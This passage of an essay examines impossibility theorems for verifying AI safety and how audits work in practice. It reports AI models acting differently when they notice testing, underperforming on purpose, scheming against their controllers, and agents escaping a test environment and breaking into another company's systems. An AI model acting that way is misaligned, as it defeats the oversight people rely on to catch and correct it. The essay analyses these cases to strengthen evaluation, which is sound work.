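1. The n test inputs divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has width 1/(n + 1) or more.
2. Place the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds in the middle of that interval.
3. All classifiers with thresholds inside the interval give the same answers on every test.
4. A sound verifier must reject them all, including the aligned half, which has width at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

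With nine tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the boundary at 0.05, the verifier rejects every aligned classifier with a threshold above zero. With 99 tests, the minimum gap is 0.005.

As Agarwal notes, this bound applies to the worst placement of the boundary, which is chosen after the verifier has fixed its tests. A verifier that knows the boundary is 0.05 can test x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ must be below 0.05, so one test settles every case except θ = 0.05. The proof also assumes that the verifier chooses all its tests in advance, although Agarwal doesn't state this. A binary search with nine tests locates θ to within 1/512, so it wrongly rejects far less than the formula's minimum of 1/20.

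Most importantly, the verifier in the proof sees only outputs. A white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal presents the limit on tests and the hardness of computation as two independent barriers, but only the second applies to a verifier that reads the weights, so for that verifier the trilemma depends on NP-hardness and the assumption that P ≠ NP.

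### Tools that achieve two of the three

| Properties | Kind of tool | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Sound and fast | Bound propagation | It fails to certify some safe networks |
| Complete and fast | Tests that reject a network only after finding a violation | It approves networks whose violations the tests miss |

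For the last pair, Agarwal suggests using a proxy, such as a reward model trained on human preferences, to score systems. But a proxy can reject an aligned system, so it is complete only relative to its own score. Ordinary testing fits the definition better.

Bound propagation computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. A simple verifier that tracks only the two ranges computes a range of −1 to 1 for the result, so it can't certify that the result is at least −0.5. It can certify this if it splits the input range at 0.5 and checks each half separately. Repeated splitting can make such a method complete, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

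Agarwal tested bound propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The output had to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier certified a box covering 49% of this region but couldn't reach a conclusion for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem about finite tests, but bound propagation doesn't use tests, and the loose ranges it computes are a separate source of failure. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact solver could easily check the whole input region. It might also find real violations, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

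### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware with settings from its developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

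ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, is a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. MathWorks still uses the benchmark as a standard example in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a guide for its 2026 software. Each hidden unit can be on or off, which gives about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns. Verifiers can handle this many because the bounds they calculate rule out most of them. Image benchmarks in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, have often had up to a few million weights, and one of the largest, VGG-16, has about 138 million.

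Even for the larger networks, the requirements are narrow. A typical one is that no slight change to a particular picture alters its label. The smallest language models in Kaneko's backdoor experiments had seven billion weights, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Also, nobody has formally defined a harmful answer in a way that covers every prompt. Progress on the competition's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that anyone could soon certify a language model's general behaviour.

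### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, combines results from several fields to argue that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The paper's main claims have very different levels of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Verifying safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error | Proof, but only for extremely small tolerances |
| Safe networks have zero volume in the space of weights | None, because the proof fails |
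| Training almost never reaches a safe network | Premises that safe networks form an extremely thin set and that training paths miss such sets |
| Learning about a rare disaster takes impractically many examples | Proof for random real-world samples, plus a premise that no other examples will do |
| Safety rules need more storage than any network has | Premise, without an estimate of either quantity |
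| Training for capability works against safety | Premise, with an informal argument |
| Some policy defeats every alignment technique | None, because replacing every policy with a harmless default is a counterexample |
| Every finite set of tests misses some unsafe policy | Proof |

The coNP result is the counterpart of the NP result above. An unsafe input is easy to confirm once someone finds it, but proving that none exists is hard. Yao turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that is unsafe wherever the formula is false. If the formula is ever false, the policy may fail on as few as one of 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so the proof covers only tolerances below 2<sup>−m</sup>.

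Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof covers that tolerance only for systems with 29 or fewer input bits. A verifier can test every input to such a system, since there are at most 537 million. With 30 or more input bits, one in a billion is larger than 2<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the number of input bits, so the proof doesn't apply. About three billion random tests can distinguish a perfect system from one that fails more than once in a billion inputs.

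The zero-volume argument is meant to show that a tiny change to the weights can make any safe network unsafe. But if a network has some safety margin, all networks with close enough weights are also safe. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set with zero volume should have contained none. The paper then extends results about perfect safety to nonzero tolerances by assuming that a looser tolerance admits fewer policies, when it admits more.

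Yao thinks all these results confirm a more basic paradox, which is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, yet need the complete rules to produce training examples. But people can label a picture as a cat, or a remark as an insult, without being able to write down a rule that covers every case.

### Verifying systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no system can be both truly general and verifiably safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide every question about whether a property holds across all finite structures. The paper's proof supports this general limit, though someone who wants to run one system on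 one computer doesn't need a guarantee that covers all finite structures. The claim that an AGI needs one depends on a further premise, that self-modification could lead to any configuration.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to whether a self-rewriting system stays safe after its next rewrite. The proof shows that if a rewriting rule makes some safe programs unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety status.

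The paper concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only once a system stops changing what it computes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every question with a single digit. Its first version always answers 0, the next always answers 1, and so on up to 9, after which the cycle repeats. The program never stops changing what it computes, but every version is safe, even if the same rewriting rule would make some other program unsafe. The paper also claims that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate, but this relies on defining generality as unrestricted self-modification.

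Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AGI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor needs its own supervisor. This theorem assumes that every supervisor is a self-modifying AGI, but a supervisor could be a small, fixed program that checks proofs. Under proof-carrying code, which the paper discusses, an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. The checker can remain simple, though it will block some safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

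A final theorem shows that if a verifier checks only finitely many outputs and approves whenever they are all correct, some system can pass by producing those correct outputs and still misbehave elsewhere. The paper extends this conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can inspect only finitely many cases. But a verifier that reads code doesn't have to check cases one by one. For example, it can prove that a one-line program that always prints 0 will do so on infinitely many inputs.

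### Restricted designs and partial guarantees

A researcher seeking impossibility results to guide work on provable safety complained on an online forum that many come from computability theory and are too general to be useful. That is a fair criticism of Rice's theorem, which applies equally to every general-purpose programming language and gives no reason to prefer one safe design to another. Results about particular kinds of system are more helpful. For instance, the computation needed to verify a ReLU network depends heavily on how many units might switch on or off within the input region being checked, and a developer can train the network so that few do.

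Rice's theorem rules out a checker that takes any program as input, always finishes and is always right. A working checker must therefore restrict the programs it takes or weaken its guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that practical checkers must accept a small but positive error rate. However, a checker can avoid errors entirely by answering "unknown" when it can't settle a case, as bound propagation does.

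Restrictions on the system can also make it less useful. A step limit may interrupt useful work, and a fixed list of permitted self-modifications may exclude valuable improvements. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of soundness, completeness and speed they give up, and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. For example, the developer of a collision-avoidance network might certify that it never advises a turn towards another aircraft within a stated range of distances and speeds, and add that the certificate doesn't cover faulty sensor readings.

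## What practitioners dropped, and how to check whether a theorem applies

There is little evidence that practitioners have acted on proofs that a class of methods fails. Most of the documented changes in practice followed disappointing experiments, and some popular methods are still used in ways that such a proof applies to.

The return to supervision in disentanglement research, which Locatello and colleagues reported in 2020, is the change most likely to have been caused by a proof. Even there, the experiments in the paper with the theorem also gave researchers a practical reason to switch.

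### Dropped after experiments

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. When the team trained probes to detect harmful requests, probes on the raw activations stayed almost perfect on kinds of request missing from their training data, while probes restricted to the autoencoders' features did noticeably worse. The team based its decision on such results, not on an impossibility theorem. It left open that the technique might be useful elsewhere, which is sensible after a failed experiment because a better autoencoder might succeed.

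The case against purely black-box audits also came mostly from experiments, though it looks more like a response to theorems. Casper and colleagues made it in January 2024, two years before Srivastava's bound. They pointed out that attacks guided by gradients find failures that unguided searches miss, and that a little further training can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. They also wrote that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The twenty-bit example shows that this is true, but they gave no proof or reference, and their case doesn't depend on it.

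*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the answers an auditor collects are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, cites measurements that cast doubt on this. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the rate of evaluation awareness was 0.8% in the written reasoning, but methods that read the model's internals found a further 6.5% that was unstated.

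Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The measurements don't show that both are always true, but assuming so may be prudent when the danger is a model escaping human control.

How much access helps an auditor depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) trained small networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it saw. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average. Access mattered most for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four language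 models, but seeing more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The fairness result fits sampling theory, because black-box tests estimate averages over common inputs well. However, the experiments don't establish limits, because Goyal and colleagues report the best auditors they found, and a better-designed auditor might perform better with the same access.

### What auditors get in 2026

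Access still depends on the developer. Charnock and colleagues noted in January that two outside groups had had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Frontier AI Auditing* described access to model internals as highly limited. Later in the year, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

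Two developers have since let evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

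NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Which theorems still apply depends on whether the evaluators could query the model, read its activations, train it and see the training records, and the word "embedded" doesn't specify this.

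Apollo Research's stated reasons for embedding evaluators are practical. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before outsiders can test the finished version, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

Official guidance and system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also combine behavioural tests with other evidence. According to Apollo Research, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It also says a developer's own evaluators should have access to written reasoning, activations and gradients where appropriate. Recent system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta report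 what models wrote about being tested. For two models, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research doesn't mention a theorem as the reason for any of these additions, but this is only weak evidence about the documents themselves because a summary can leave reasons out.

### Kept despite a proof

Bilodeau and colleagues' *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* lists uses of SHAP and similar methods in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and the study of chemical binding. These uses all predate the theorem, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Newer work suggests that SHAP remains popular, since researchers were still proposing repairs in 2025 and 2026, and warnings about such methods were still appearing on a Bank of England staff blog. None of these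 sources identifies a hospital or bank that dropped SHAP because of the theorem, or one that considered the theorem and kept SHAP.

It can also be unclear whether the theorem covers a particular use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death between two groups of patients. But a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so each feature has only two possible values. The theorem needs features with more than a few, because its proof alters the model at values away from the example being explained.

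The inference is still unsafe, because effects that cancel out can also produce a score of zero, as in the earlier example with two switches. The cancer researchers used a better check when they loosened the criteria and recalculated the hazard ratio.

Developers also still argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. This argument can be part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The evidence is mainly the model's failures on tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack.

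Because the bound on ability is one-sided, Mahran concludes that a safety case of this kind that rests on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperated. Mahran's paper appeared only in October 2026, so it is too early to look for its influence. The weakness was already known by 2024, when Barnett and Thiergart wrote, in a paper Mahran quotes, that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds.

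When developers have stopped relying on their models' inability to cause harm, it has usually been because the models got better at the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 for reasons that involved no theorem: the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons had improved, and the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed the safeguards.

Some proposals now treat behavioural tests as one part of a larger argument. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer should be able to support about whether a model tries to undermine the people who control it. The claims are that training didn't reward such attempts, that strong tests found no tendency towards them, that none occurred while the company used the model internally, and that the developer would have noticed any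 reasoning that led to one. Only the claim about tests is the kind Mahran's theorem addresses.

### Six questions to ask about a theorem

A reader can check whether an impossibility result rules out a particular technique by asking six questions in order. If any answer is "no", the result doesn't rule out the technique, but that doesn't show that the technique works.

1. *Does the technique belong to the method class?* The place to look is the definition in the theorem, since titles and abstracts often claim more. A "no" permits people to keep using the technique as far as this theorem is concerned, though another may apply. The gradient of a single logit isn't complete, so it escapes the attribution theorem, but it is still vulnerable to a function added to every logit.

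2. *Does the technique use only the access that the proof assumes?* If not, the next step is to return to the indistinguishable pair and ask whether the extra access would reveal a difference. If it would, the proof no longer applies and the technique is worth testing. If the two systems would still look the same, the extra access hasn't helped. For example, the weights of a model don't show how often its users will send a trigger.

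3. *Can the systems in the proof arise from ordinary training?* A "no" permits an evaluator to treat the theorem as a warning about deliberate attackers and to rely on experiments with normally trained models. This is reasonable only if nobody with the skill to plant such a system had the opportunity. The "no" also needs evidence, because a strange-looking construction may have a natural counterpart. Shah and colleagues found misleading gradients in networks that nobody had designed to mislead.

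4. *Is the task in the theorem the one that matters?* A "no" permits a switch to the task that does matter. A bank that can't detect a backdoor may be able to remove it, and SHAP scores that can't guide an applicant may help an analyst to discard useless features. The new task needs its own evidence of success.

5. *Is a worst-case guarantee necessary?* A "no" permits the use of a method with a measured error rate, provided that the measurements come from cases like those in use. A company that sorts customer complaints can live with an average. If an opponent chooses the cases, or if one failure would be catastrophic, the average isn't enough.

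6. *Do experts still believe the hardness assumption?* Many theorems have none, and the question then falls away. A "no" means that the theorem no longer supports its conclusion, and people can start looking for an efficient method again. They may not find a practical one, because an algorithm can refute an assumption in theory and still be far too slow to run.

If none of the answers to these questions exempts the technique from the theorem, it can't do the job as stated. The evaluator then has to change the access, the systems allowed, the task or the standard.

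### A model that fails its tests

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't break into a computer network without human help. The model attempted 200 practice networks and broke into none. The developer then fine-tuned it on worked solutions, and it still broke into none.

The first result is strong evidence about behaviour. If the 200 networks are a random sample from a larger collection, the model's success rate on that collection is below ln(20)/200, or about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for the same prompts and tools, and only if the test worked properly, since a faulty tool that stopped every attack would also have produced zero successes.

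The theorem matters when the developer goes from claiming that the model does not do something to claiming that it cannot. The test suite measures only the behaviour of an unchanged model, so the method class and access match those in the theorem. The task also matches, because the developer wants to distinguish inability from concealment. Mahran's theorem has no hardness assumption, and a developer who wants to exclude a catastrophe needs something close to a worst-case guarantee.

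Nobody can yet confidently rule out that ordinary training could produce a model that hides this skill. Haroen and colleagues found that none of 13 models reliably concealed a goal, but other models have underperformed after reading a note that gave them a reason to. Under the theorem, therefore, the 200 failures alone don't justify concluding that the model lacks the skill.

Fine-tuning alters the model, so Mahran's theorem doesn't cover it. The value of the unchanged score depends on how often the same fine-tuning would have exposed a hidden skill. Suppose the developer initially puts the probability of concealment at 10%, and that a model without the skill shows no improvement 80% of the time. The calculation then depends on the exposure rate:

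| Share of hidden skills that fine-tuning exposes | Probability of concealment after no improvement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01/(0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.08/(0.08 + 0.72), or 10% |

With the lower exposure rate, the fine-tuning result doesn't change the developer's estimate. A low rate is quite possible if the worked solutions don't closely match the hidden skill, as the auditing game showed.

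The most useful further evidence would therefore be a measurement of how often fine-tuning exposes a hidden skill. Another team could take models known to have a comparable skill, train them to hide it, and give them to the developer's testers, mixed with models that lack it. If fine-tuning exposed ten hidden skills out of ten, the true rate for models of that kind would be at least 74%, with 95% confidence. The models without the skill would show how often fine-tuning raises scores when there is no hidden skill to expose. Skills that researchers deliberately train a model to hide may be easier to recover than skills a model hides on its own, so even a perfect result would leave some doubt.

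A builder might be able to make the problem harder by deliberately locking a skill away so that fine-tuning doesn't recover it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor based on digital signatures can survive further training, which suggests this may be possible. Records of who trained the model, and how, are better evidence against a locked skill than more fine-tuning.

Other evidence should come from sources that the model can't influence. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the others miss, provided that the evaluator cross-checks the sources and the model doesn't affect the others. Training data might show how much material on network attacks the model saw. Tests of component skills, such as reading network traffic or writing attack code, might show that it can do every step separately. Another grader who reads the same transcripts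 for the same signs adds nothing, because a new monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that the existing ones can't.

A probe that found detailed knowledge of network attacks in the model's activations could count against the developer's claim. Finding nothing would be much less informative, because Mahran's theory implies that a probe can prove information is absent only if the probe loses none of the information it reads. Casper and colleagues suggest that if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics, but an evaluator can never try every classifier.

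With this evidence, the developer could defend the narrower claim that the model broke into none of 200 networks and that fine-tuning, which exposed all ten planted skills, found nothing. The claim would apply only to the tools and training budget used, and users with better tools might get further. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer needs safeguards that would work even if the model had the skill.

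### Giving up too much

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, machines that learned to classify simple patterns. A perceptron has a layer of fixed feature detectors, and training adjusts the weights connecting them to a single output unit. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines have severe limits.

The best-known example is the function that the four-unit network computed earlier, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a single unit gives the bits weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, and outputs 1 when the total exceeds a threshold t. To compute the function, it must satisfy four conditions:

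- With neither bit on, the total must not exceed the threshold, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first bit on, it must, so w<sub>1</sub> > t.
- With only the second bit on, it must, so w<sub>2</sub> > t.
- With both on, it must not, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last condition. Minsky and Papert also proved much more general results. For instance, a perceptron that determines whether an image has an odd number of black pixels needs at least one detector connected to every pixel.

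These theorems concern machines with one layer of trained weights. Researchers knew in 1969 that a network with a hidden layer can compute the two-bit function, but they had no good way to train hidden layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about such networks, and they called for research to test it. Many readers nevertheless concluded that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised a method for training hidden layers and demonstrated it on the two-bit function, among other tasks.

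Participants and historians disagree about how much harm the book did. In the familiar account, it cut off funding for neural networks for more than a decade. Minsky and Papert replied in their 1988 edition that progress had already stalled for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the proofs were open to several interpretations, and that the most damning one became the official history because it helped to legitimise the rival approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules. Some researchers kept working on neural networks throughout the 1970s. Whichever account is right, anyone who abandoned networks with several trained layers because of these theorems failed to ask the first question on the list, since such networks were outside the method class.

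### Ignoring a proof that applies

In 1992, WEB Technologies announced DataFiles/16, a program it claimed could compress virtually any large file to about a sixteenth of its size without losing information. The company also said that running the program repeatedly on its own output could reduce virtually any amount of data to less than 1,024 bytes.

A counting argument refutes this. A file of less than 1,024 bytes has fewer than 8,192 bits, so there are fewer than 2<sup>8,192</sup> such files, but there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> files of a million bits. If two of the larger files shrink to the same small file, no program can restore both, so almost none of the million-bit files can be compressed that far.

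This argument doesn't apply to ordinary compression programs, because they aren't meant to shrink every file. They exploit the repetition in text and pictures, and they leave random data the same size or make it slightly longer. The argument did apply to WEB Technologies' product, because the company promised that it could keep compressing its own output, in which little repetition would remain. No working version ever reached the market, and neither a better algorithm nor a faster computer could have produced one, because the proof covers every possible program and needs no hardness assumption.
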